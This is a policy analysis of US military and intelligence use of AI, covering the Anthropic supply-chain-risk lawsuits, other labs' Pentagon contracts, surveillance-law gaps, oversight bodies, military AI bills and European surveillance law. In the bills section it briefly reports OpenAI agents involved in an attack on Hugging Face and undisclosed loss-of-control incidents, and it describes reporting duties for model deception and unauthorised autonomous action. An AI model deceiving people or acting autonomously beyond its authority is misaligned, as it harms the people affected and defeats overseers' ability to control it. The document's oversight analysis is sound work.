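The first rulings differed. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that on 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, and that the administration appealed. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war.

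#### The ruling in San Francisco

By August the government had submitted its evidence, and Lin wrote that "the record is slim". She set aside the section 3252 designation because Anthropic had openly enforced a limit in a contract and was not an adversary intent on sabotage. She also ruled that the department had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI.

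In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that courts may review national security decisions but thinks Lin gave too little weight to operational uncertainty. Thayer argues that if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses, a commander cannot be sure the system will work when needed.

#### The ruling in Washington

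The appeals court accepted much of that reasoning by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that "manipulate" in section 4713 does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the court counted this as manipulation because it changes how the product works. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying it had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions.

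The statute also requires the government to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority let the Pentagon make a "clean break" rather than spend time and money reviewing Claude's uses system by system. The majority also doubted that the designation had harmed Anthropic's reputation more than an ordinary termination would have, and pointed to reports that investors valued the company at over $900 billion. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. Both figures can be right, since a fast-growing company can lose a lot of business and still rise in value.

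The two courts' rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. The appeals court found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements. It noted that the department had worked with the company for years while the company campaigned for AI safety. That history is good evidence that the Pentagon did not object to such views in general, but weaker evidence of its motives in February 2026, when the company was publicly criticising the Pentagon itself.

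Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would allow the government to designate any contractor that openly and honestly enforces a restriction officials dislike.

Lawyers for contractors have similar worries. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) notes that a software company might now count as a risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying, or if it sends routine updates. The government would still have to find that the danger is significant and that no milder remedy is available, but the ruling suggests that judges will defer heavily to such findings.

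The ban forbids contractors from using Claude "as part of the performance" of a contract, but it is also unclear whether this covers, for example, a payroll program that contains Claude. Some companies may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. The ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's argument that the judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every contractor. Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon had given it no chance to respond before the designation. The majority had held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough, given the need to act quickly.

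On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept because the ruling could affect ordinary software contracts. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the request since.

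### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the February announcement. According to the excerpts it published, the Pentagon may use its models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to existing policy, since Directive 3000.09 often requires only appropriate human judgement. OpenAI argued that running its models only in the cloud was also a practical safeguard, because they could not operate inside a weapon that had lost its connection.

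After public criticism, OpenAI and the department added a clause that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The clause also covers deliberate tracking with personal data that the government has bought, a practice that existing law arguably allows. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its services under this contract without a further agreement.

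On paper, this comes close to one of the limits Anthropic wanted. One difference is that the clause forbids only intentional surveillance, so the government could argue that it collected data about Americans by accident. The clause also begins by referring to applicable law, which gives the government's lawyers more room to interpret it. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, and that a looser Directive 3000.09 would therefore not loosen the contract. Outsiders would need the full text to check this.

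Other companies reportedly accepted broader terms. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to allow all lawful uses shortly before the deadline that Anthropic let pass. In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to allow use for "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract reportedly states that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives the company no veto over lawful operations. This wording may influence a cautious official, but Google would find it hard to enforce, particularly on a classified network where it cannot see what its customer is doing.

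The Pentagon therefore found other suppliers quickly. Anthropic's refusal did the company serious harm. It kept Anthropic's model out of certain uses, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using other frontier models for them.

### How much a ban on unlawful surveillance forbids

NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, and the contracts allow "lawful" uses. Both phrases rule out only what other laws already forbid, and those laws have the gaps described in earlier sections. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would also cover surveillance that those laws allow.

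| What an agency does with AI | Does a ban on unlawful surveillance forbid it? | Would a ban on mass surveillance forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Listens to thousands of Americans' phone calls at home without a court order | Yes | Yes |
| Buys and analyses the location records of millions of American phones | Not in the agencies' view, and the Supreme Court has not decided | Almost certainly |
| Combines bought data and public posts into profiles of a city's residents | Probably not, if the agency obtained each item lawfully | Almost certainly |
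| Has a model pick out Americans from messages collected under Section 702 | Unclear | Depends on how many people the model examines and what "mass" means |

Under the second kind of ban, "mass" could mean a thousand people or a million, so a company and an agency may honestly disagree about whether the ban covers a project. Someone has to settle such disputes, and the supplier's staff may lack the security clearance to learn the facts.

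One advantage of pointing to the law is that the ban can become stronger without anyone rewriting it. When the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* that obtaining two hours of phone-location data from Google was a search, the ban came to cover agencies that demand such data without a warrant or an emergency. The ban can also become weaker if Congress repeals a protection. The word "unauthorized" adds some strength because it should also cover breaches of internal rules such as the Attorney General's procedures, but the executive branch can change many of those rules by itself.

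Most of the time, the government's own lawyers decide what the law means, often in secret. From 2006, the NSA based its bulk collection of phone records on a law that let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers considered nearly everyone's records relevant, and the FISC repeatedly approved the collection. Edward Snowden later revealed the programme, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised it. Before then, a ban on unlawful surveillance would not have stopped the collection, because officials believed, or at least maintained, that it was lawful.

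Developers could train a model to refuse illegal orders, an idea known as law-following AI, but this would not prevent any use that the law permits.

### Who should draw the line

Many people think that elected officials alone should decide how the military uses a lawful product, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Any rule on suppliers' restrictions also has to apply to those that Anthropic's admirers would dislike, such as a ban on using a model to defend a particular ally or to investigate a political movement that the supplier's owner supports. The military cannot plan a defence if what it may use depends on the changing views of several companies' boards.

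The position is weaker when "elected officials" means only the president and his appointees. No statute clearly settles whether the military may profile Americans using bought data. The House voted in 2024 to stop agencies, including the Defense Department, from buying some of that data without a warrant, but the Senate never took up the bill. A demand for all lawful uses therefore lets the executive rely on a gap in the law that one chamber has voted to narrow. The record from the 1950s to the 2020s also gives little reason to trust an agency's private view of what is lawful. An elected government also keeps full authority over its operations when a company declines to sell to it, because it can buy from another supplier, as the Pentagon did.

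There are reasons to let a supplier refuse to sell AI for some uses. A developer usually knows its model's faults better than the buyer does, so its warning that the model is not ready to fire weapons is useful. When AI replaces staff who might have objected to an order, a supplier's refusal also partly takes their place, because the supplier may be the only outsider who knows enough to object. Thayer himself accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

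A supplier's control over a model after delivery raises a separate problem. If a ship's crew relied on a model to tell incoming missiles from civilian aircraft, and the supplier decided during an attack that this had become autonomous warfare, switching the model off could kill the crew. A contract could deal with this by listing the excluded uses before the sale and forbidding the supplier to change a system in service without notice, except for agreed emergency repairs. A government that disliked the exclusions could buy elsewhere. This approach would address the Pentagon's reasonable fear about reliability without treating an open disagreement as a security threat, and it is close to the distinction Henderson drew in her dissent.

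Even so, a private refusal is a poor long-term safeguard. It depends on which company has the contract and who runs that company. The government can punish the company with a designation, and other suppliers will have noticed what happened to Anthropic. The company can also drop the limit, and the people it protects have no say in that decision and may never learn of it.

Legislation would avoid most of these problems, because a statute binds every agency and every supplier, and a president cannot repeal it alone. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, argues that the authority to set these limits belongs with Congress. He wants lawmakers to put NSPM-11's main elements into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules once they exist. Members of Congress have introduced bills in response to the dispute.

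Copying the ban into a statute would change little, because it covers only surveillance that is already unlawful. Congress would have to name the practices it wants to stop, such as building profiles of Americans from bought data without a warrant. Horowitz also suggests that parts of the administration may not feel bound by the rules Congress sets. A statute would at least give courts and inspectors a definite rule to enforce.

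Contracts also cannot limit agencies' use of AI for a practical reason: agencies can use models without a supplier's continuing cooperation. NSPM-11 directs them to adapt open-source models and allows them to build their own. When an agency runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the company that made the model may not know about the project, and so cannot object to it.

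## Legislators, courts and inspectors as checks

When an agency runs a downloaded model on its own computers, only people with a legal right to inspect the agency can act as an outside check. In the United States these are mainly congressional committees, a secret court, the agencies' inspectors general and a small privacy board.

### What the overseers can see and compel

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can compel | Where AI strains it |
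|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities | Testimony and documents, by subpoena | A few dozen staff on each committee cover 18 agencies |
| Armed services committees | Military programmes, weapons and budgets | Testimony and documents, by subpoena | An update can change a system after the committee's briefing |
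| FISC | What the government files, including the rule-breaking it reports | Changes to surveillance procedures, as a condition of approval | It approves written rules, which may not describe how a model chooses |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all of their own agency's records | Documents from outside the government, by subpoena, but no change in the agency's conduct | A log may show what a model produced but not why |
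| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Executive-branch records on counterterrorism, including secret ones | Nothing directly, though it can ask the Attorney General for subpoenas | Agencies use the same models for work unrelated to terrorism |

#### The committees

Legislative committees depend on agencies to answer their questions honestly. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied that it did not, or "not wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was wrong, but he could not say so without disclosing classified information. The public learned about the collection three months later from Edward Snowden.

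AI makes it harder for overseers to know what to ask. A committee told that a model summarises intelligence reports may not think to ask whether the model also determines which Americans' messages an analyst reads first.

Congressional subpoenas usually need the support of the committee's chair or a majority of its members, so the minority party can seldom force anyone to answer. Democrats will gain this power in January 2027, having won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats and outside groups have signalled that they want to examine agencies' AI surveillance tools and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

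The new majorities are still well short of the two-thirds that Congress needs to override a veto. Officials who defy a subpoena are hard to punish, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute them. Congress has more leverage through funding, since the agencies need new money every year.

Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Without such a panel, several committees may each see only part of a system that the military, the FBI and Homeland Security all use. A cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to look into AI failures quickly, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas and would rely on its members' contacts.

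#### The surveillance court and its advisers

The FISC normally hears only the government's side. Since 2015 it has been able to call on outside advisers with security clearances, and it is supposed to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. Some are experts on privacy and others on technology.

These advisers can change the result. In 2024 Congress expanded the use of Section 702 to vet foreigners who want to enter the country. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, an adviser warned the court that this could reveal Americans' identities. The NSA now generally passes on information about Americans in such cases only if it is necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking. This may go too far, according to the article, because an American's name could matter if intelligence files tie the applicant to an American drug smuggler.

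But neither the judges nor their advisers can search an agency's computers for problems. They rely on the government to report its own mistakes, and the Justice Department took about six months to tell the court about the FBI's filter. The court also has no authority over data that agencies buy, most interception abroad or the military's choice of targets, so it may never hear of many uses of AI.

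#### The inspectors general

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched computer files used by Senate staff, who were investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners. The agency's director had publicly denied it. An outsider could hardly have confirmed the search, because the evidence was on the CIA's own network.

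The Defense Secretary can stop an inspector's investigation to protect national security, but must tell Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 in one night, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that September that he had broken a law requiring 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons. She did not reinstate them, partly because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

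The inspectors' offices stayed open, and their auditors can still examine AI systems. But new inspectors who know how easily they can be fired may be slower to start investigations that would embarrass the president.

#### The privacy board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It has five seats and needs a quorum of three to take official action. According to EPIC (2025), the board announced on 27 January 2025 that the White House had removed three members, leaving only Beth Williams, who works part-time. Hendrix (2025) notes in *Watching the Watchers* that the three were the board's Democrats. Williams was still the only member in April 2026, when the staff published their report on Section 702.

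Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Their *Complaint* (2025) describes the board as an independent overseer of counterterrorism policy. A district judge ruled for them in May 2025, but the government appealed, according to *Wyden Leads 11 Members of Congress Urging Appeals Court to Uphold Independence* (2025), from Senator Wyden's office.

The Justice Department argues that Congress never protected members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) from removal, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*. In November 2026, the members' lawyer told the appeals court that Congress had shown its intent to protect them by moving the board out of the president's executive office and deleting a key clause from its statute, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked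 Firing By Trump*. The original 2004 law had members serve at the president's pleasure. The court's ruling could also affect other agencies, as James (2026) notes in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

The removals came at a bad time for the oversight of AI. The board lost Felten, a computer scientist, after asking the public in 2024 for comments on AI in counterterrorism. EPIC (2024) urged the board to find out whether the agencies keep logs of what their AI does, who tests it and how often human reviewers overrule it. EPIC also warned of a "double black box", in which a secret agency uses a system whose reasoning nobody can fully explain.

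The new Senate cannot make Trump nominate members, but it could refuse to confirm his other nominees until he does. EPIC suggested this tactic in January 2025, when Trump's party controlled the Senate and had little reason to try it.

### Why ordinary lawsuits often fail

People who think that an agency has wronged them can also sue, but many cases end before a judge considers whether the agency broke the law. *Laird v. Tatum* ruled out lawsuits based only on the chilling effect of surveillance. *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made it hard for people to sue when they suspect that the NSA is reading their messages.

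The plaintiffs in *Clapper* were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who regularly spoke to foreigners whom the NSA was likely to target under Section 702. Some of them travelled abroad to have these conversations in person. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because a future injury must be "certainly impending". In the majority's view, their case depended on a chain of guesses:

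1. The government would target their foreign contacts.
2. It would use Section 702, although it had other ways to intercept messages.
3. The FISC would approve.
4. The interception would succeed.
5. The plaintiffs' own messages would be among those intercepted.

The majority held that the money the plaintiffs had spent on travel did not give them the right to sue, because otherwise anyone could get into court by paying to avoid an uncertain harm. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that the interception was as likely as most future events that people sensibly expect.

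The government had assured the Court that its decision would not prevent challenges to the programme, because prosecutors had to notify defendants if they used evidence from it. In fact, prosecutors had not been notifying defendants when the evidence came from the programme indirectly, and began only in late 2013. If an agency uses a model to sort the messages, a plaintiff may also have to show that the model singled them out.

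A plaintiff who has standing can still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused because the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report became public decades later and contained evidence of poor maintenance but no details of the secret equipment.

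The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the NSA's interception of internet traffic. An appeals court accepted in 2017 that the foundation had standing to sue, but dismissed the case in 2021 because the NSA could not defend itself without revealing how the programme worked. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that FISA's procedure for judges to examine surveillance evidence in private does not displace the state secrets privilege.

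The state secrets privilege has a legitimate purpose, since a trial could reveal to a foreign government which of its communications are safe from interception. But the privilege is especially damaging to cases about AI. To show that a model unfairly flags members of one religion, a plaintiff would need its instructions, its logs and the data it searched, and an agency would probably call all of these secret. California could challenge the deployment in Los Angeles, and Anthropic could challenge its designation as a supply-chain risk, because the government had acted openly and the harm was easy to show.

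### Three bills on military AI

Congress could give the overseers clearer rules to enforce. In 2026, three Democratic senators introduced bills aimed at the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

Elissa Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is the shortest and consists mainly of three prohibitions and a waiver. Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act would require a designated commander to keep ultimate authority over any use of force involving AI weapons, according to MeriTalk. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would generally prohibit the military from deploying autonomous weapons unless Congress approves them, according to her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026).

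| | AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | HALO Act (Schiff) | Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No AI to carry out a launch or detonation | No removing humans from decisions to use them | No AI to use them or to select their targets |
| Surveillance at home | No monitoring or profiling without a legal basis specific to the individual | No profiling based solely on constitutionally protected activities; no acquiring personal data in breach of federal privacy protections | No domestic surveillance of US persons |
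| Autonomous weapons | No lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | A designated commander keeps ultimate authority | Banned, with exceptions such as missile interception and non-lethal force |
| Who can make exceptions | The Defense Secretary, for weapons only and for up to a year at a time | MeriTalk's account describes no waiver | Congress, by a joint resolution that lasts three years |
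| Records | The reasons and test results behind each waiver | How people made decisions and selected targets | Logs that allow investigation, plus written approval by a senior official |
| Enforcement | Notice to Congress within 5 days of a waiver | Reviews before and after major changes; protection for whistleblowers | Notice to Congress 15 days before deployment; reporting duties in contracts |

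#### Surveillance

Slotkin's ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", so it covers data from brokers. Military intelligence could not run a model over data from every phone near a protest, because it would have no reason specific to each phone's owner. The ban protects anyone in the United States, including a foreign student, but not an American living abroad.

Gillibrand's Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, protects US persons and describes the technology more precisely. It defines a "persistent person-centric analytic product" as a dossier, watchlist, score, profile or similar record about an identifiable person. A language model can produce such a record from bought data. The bill makes exceptions for purposes such as cybersecurity and protecting troops, and officials could try to stretch the exception for protecting troops to cover a protest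 outside a base.

Schiff's bill has a familiar weakness in the word "solely". Its limit on acquiring data would also achieve little if a court agreed with the agencies that their data purchases are legal. But the bill covers military help to other agencies, including logistics, intelligence and operational support, according to Schiff's office. It could therefore apply if the Army analysed a crowd for Homeland Security.

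#### Weapons

Slotkin's bill requires only "appropriate" human judgement and supervision in the use of lethal force, much as Pentagon policy already does. MeriTalk describes the bill as requiring human authorisation, which would be stricter. The bill adds some protection by tying other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which would still apply to those uses if the Pentagon issued a looser version.

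The Defense Secretary could waive the rule in extraordinary circumstances. He would have to certify that the system was no more likely to act against the commander's intentions than a trained human operator doing the same job under the same conditions. The test is sensible, but the official who wants the weapon also decides whether the weapon meets it.

Gillibrand's bill leaves that decision to Congress, under a faster procedure than usual. It is also stricter on nuclear weapons than Slotkin's bill, which would let AI choose the targets as long as a person carried out the launch.

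Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a separate House bill with support from both parties would, for the first five years, require commanders to check every target AI proposes against a source that does not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt.

#### Reports of failures

Gillibrand's bill is the only one known to require AI companies to report failures to the Pentagon. A company that supplies a frontier model would have 72 hours to report theft of a model or tampering with it, and seven days to report worrying behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees.

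The duty covers any model the supplier develops, including one it has not sold to the military. It might not have helped much with the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI came forward soon after it identified its own agents. But if California is right that OpenAI did not publicly disclose most of its loss-of-control incidents, the clause could have brought many of them to Congress's attention. The Pentagon would still have to notice if a company failed to report, and the bill's reporting section sets no fine.

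### The Pentagon's objections

The Pentagon says it already follows the rules Slotkin wants. According to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*, an official said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the department pointed to its existing guidelines.

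If that is true, a law would place little burden on the department. Slotkin told military officials at a hearing that there was "really no law" on the subject, and blamed Congress. The official's statement also does not settle the disputed cases, because the Pentagon does not accept that buying Americans' location data is illegal. A future defence secretary could also rewrite the guidelines.

The department's argument against Anthropic was that lawful military decisions belong to the government. That argument does not work against a statute, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces.

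A stronger objection is that rules can slow the military down in a war. American forces are using AI to process intelligence in the conflict with Iran. General Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has said that the tools sift large amounts of data in seconds. He also said that people remain responsible for decisions to use force, so a rule requiring this would not stop the work he described. But waiting for Congress to vote on a new weapon could lead to more deaths if the enemy already had something similar.

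Slotkin's waiver meets that concern better than Gillibrand's vote in Congress, but it is a weaker check on the secretary. In extraordinary circumstances, though, Gillibrand's bill would let the department notify Congress up to 48 hours after deploying a high-risk system, instead of 15 days before.

The same case is harder to make for surveillance at home. Slotkin's bill requires an individual reason for such surveillance, which an agency already has if it believes a particular person is planning an attack. The bill allows no waiver of this requirement.

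### The authorisation bills for 2027

None of the three bills needs to pass on its own, because Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year and members can attach other measures to it. Gillibrand had no co-sponsors when she announced her bill, but she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the previous year's act already requires the Pentagon to report Directive 3000.09 waivers to Congress.

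#### The Senate committee's rules on AI weapons

According to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Slotkin expected the Senate Armed Services Committee to include her text in its draft and took this as a sign that both parties wanted limits. In June the committee instead relied largely on the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Republican majority accepted the bill into the draft.

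Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rules the panel approved. Systems would have to let human operators supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to test them in realistic conditions and keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. AI could never decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it could help choose nuclear targets.

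The committee's text also encourages the military to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. That is a serious omission because the rules on profiling Americans with purchased data are much less clear than the existing, detailed policy on weapons.

#### The House bill and the final negotiations

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The bill would create a programme to report and fix AI failures and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House committee's version also included a plan to deploy new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

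In the Senate, an attempt to begin debate failed on 14 July because Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the level of spending. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the full House's bill with the Senate committee's. The same month, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong limits in the final version.

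Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still discussing what to add, especially restrictions on selling AI chips to China. No agreed text appears to have been public by then, so the committee's June draft remains the best guide to what the Senate might accept. Any bill not enacted by early January expires with the present Congress, and its sponsors would have to start again.

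#### The intelligence bill

A separate bill authorises the intelligence agencies' work. The latest Senate text found is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which dates from 20 May and has 11 sections on AI. Judging by their titles, most call for reviews, reports, research or better policies. The Director of National Intelligence would review how agencies use AI to support targeting, and AI output used in that work would need a clear label. One section would ban certain AI models from the agencies' systems.

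Some sections outside the AI chapter may matter as much. One, about the director, is titled "No police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions." Congress used nearly the same words to limit the CIA in 1947, and they would now apply to the official who leads the Super Intelligence Force.

Another section of the bill would help whistleblowers. An intelligence employee who wants to take an urgent complaint directly to the committees must first get instructions on how to do so securely. The bill would let the employee go ahead without them if the director had not replied after seven days. That could matter if a programmer found that a model was singling out the president's critics and the director chose not to respond.

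### What the bills leave open

None of the provisions described above would give Congress or the courts their own means of testing a secret model. Suppose an inspector general wants to know whether a model that ranks intercepted messages treats Muslims as more dangerous. The inspector could give it thousands of pairs of messages that are identical except for the sender's name. This would require the exact version the agency uses, a classified computer that can run it, realistic messages, and cleared staff who know how to design the test. A log of past rankings could not replace this test, because real messages differ in many other ways.

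Checking a weapon can take even more work. If trained operators hit the wrong target once in 1,000 attempts, a system would have to complete about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake for a tester to be 95 percent confident that it was at least as good. A major software update could mean repeating the trials. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to do this kind of testing, but the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

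A House amendment proposed in June (House Rules Committee, 2026) called for recommendations on improving the Pentagon's ability to test AI. Better testing could catch some mistakes, but it would strengthen the department rather than its overseers. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995. EPIC told the privacy board in 2024 that overseers need the technical capacity to review how intelligence agencies develop and train their AI.

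The three senators' bills also apply only to the Defense Department. The FBI, the CIA and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could still use AI to profile people from data they buy, unless they relied on military help that the HALO Act covers. If the NSA could not profile someone in Ohio, the FBI might still be able to buy the same data and do so.

The bills rely heavily on notices to Congress, many of which would probably contain classified details. Slotkin's bill requires an unclassified notice of each waiver but lets the secretary put whatever he considers necessary in a classified annex. A senator who read there that a weapon had failed its tests would face much the same limits on speaking publicly as Wyden did in 2013.

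## How Britain, Europe and New Zealand bind their agencies

While Congress debates rules for military AI, the European Union already has a general AI law, but it almost entirely excludes military and intelligence agencies. European agencies are subject mainly to older privacy and surveillance law, which judges have applied to bulk interception and are only beginning to apply to AI.

### What the AI laws leave out

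The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and requires safeguards such as human supervision for riskier ones, including many police systems. Horsley (2024), New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence, notes in the survey *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation* that the Act exempts military and national security tools. The exemption, in Article 2(3), covers systems sold or used "exclusively" for those purposes. It applies whoever does the work, including a private contractor building software for a spy agency.

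The act's preamble gives the reasons. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and secret work has its own operational needs and national rules. The lawmakers also thought international law was the more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The treaties are a good reason for the EU not to write these rules, but they do not explain why national parliaments have mostly not written them either.

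The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a security service lends its facial recognition system to police who are looking for burglars, the act applies to that use. A company that sells the same product to spies and to ordinary police must make sure it complies with the act, although the spies' use stays exempt.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States signed it. Under Article 3, governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. The article also excludes national defence, which has been outside the organisation's remit since 1949. Exempt activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. Governments already had those duties, so the condition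 mainly stops them from treating the exemption as permission to ignore them.

The most important of those duties come from the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU country. Article 8 protects private life and correspondence. A government may interfere with them for national security, but only under a clear law and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society.

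EU privacy law also applies to some of the companies that agencies depend on. In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law covers government orders requiring phone companies to hand over data in bulk, even for national security. The law does not cover an agency that taps a cable by itself.

### The Strasbourg court on bulk interception

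After Edward Snowden revealed that GCHQ was copying traffic from internet cables, journalists and campaigners took Britain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to find threats they do not yet know about. It held that the intrusion grows as an agency moves from copying the traffic to searching it, reading the results and keeping or sharing them. A state therefore needs safeguards at every stage, and its law must set out:

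- the grounds for bulk interception
- the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications
- how someone authorises it
- how the agency selects, examines and uses the material
- what precautions it takes before sharing the material
- how long it may intercept and store, and when it must delete
- how an independent authority supervises all this, and what it can do about breaches
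- how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards

Britain's old system failed in three ways. A minister, rather than someone independent of the government, authorised the interception. The applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use. Analysts could also search for a particular person, for instance by email address, without first getting approval inside the agency.

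One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought the court had conceded far too much by accepting bulk interception at all. The concession matters more now because AI can read a much larger share of what an agency copies. But the court's list covers how an agency "selects" material, whether or not anyone types a name. A lawyer could therefore argue that a government needs clear rules for a model that picks out suspicious people unprompted, a case the American definition of a query may not cover. The Strasbourg court does not appear to have ruled on such a model.

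### Germany and the rights of foreigners abroad

Most surveillance law protects a country's own people more than foreigners. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected that approach for the foreign intelligence service, the BND. The complainants, mostly foreign journalists working abroad, had challenged a law that let the BND intercept foreigners' communications with few limits. The government argued that the German constitution did not protect them.

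The court ruled that the constitution binds German officials wherever they act, so its guarantees of private communications and press freedom protect foreigners abroad from the BND. The court did not forbid the interception, but it required parliament to define the purposes precisely, protect journalists' sources and lawyers' clients, restrict sharing with foreign agencies and create strong independent oversight. Parliament set up the Independent Control Council, whose members come from Germany's highest courts and check that interception is legal before it starts.

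By contrast, the broker in Dubai whom the NSA was watching would have no Fourth Amendment rights. The German approach also helps citizens whose messages are intercepted along with a foreigner's, because the agency has to justify the interception more carefully from the start. An agency can object that this slows its work and protects people who may be working for a hostile state.

In October 2024 the same court applied this reasoning to cyberattacks. It held that detecting them can justify intercepting international communications, but that the law lacked some safeguards, and it gave parliament until the end of 2026 to fix the law.

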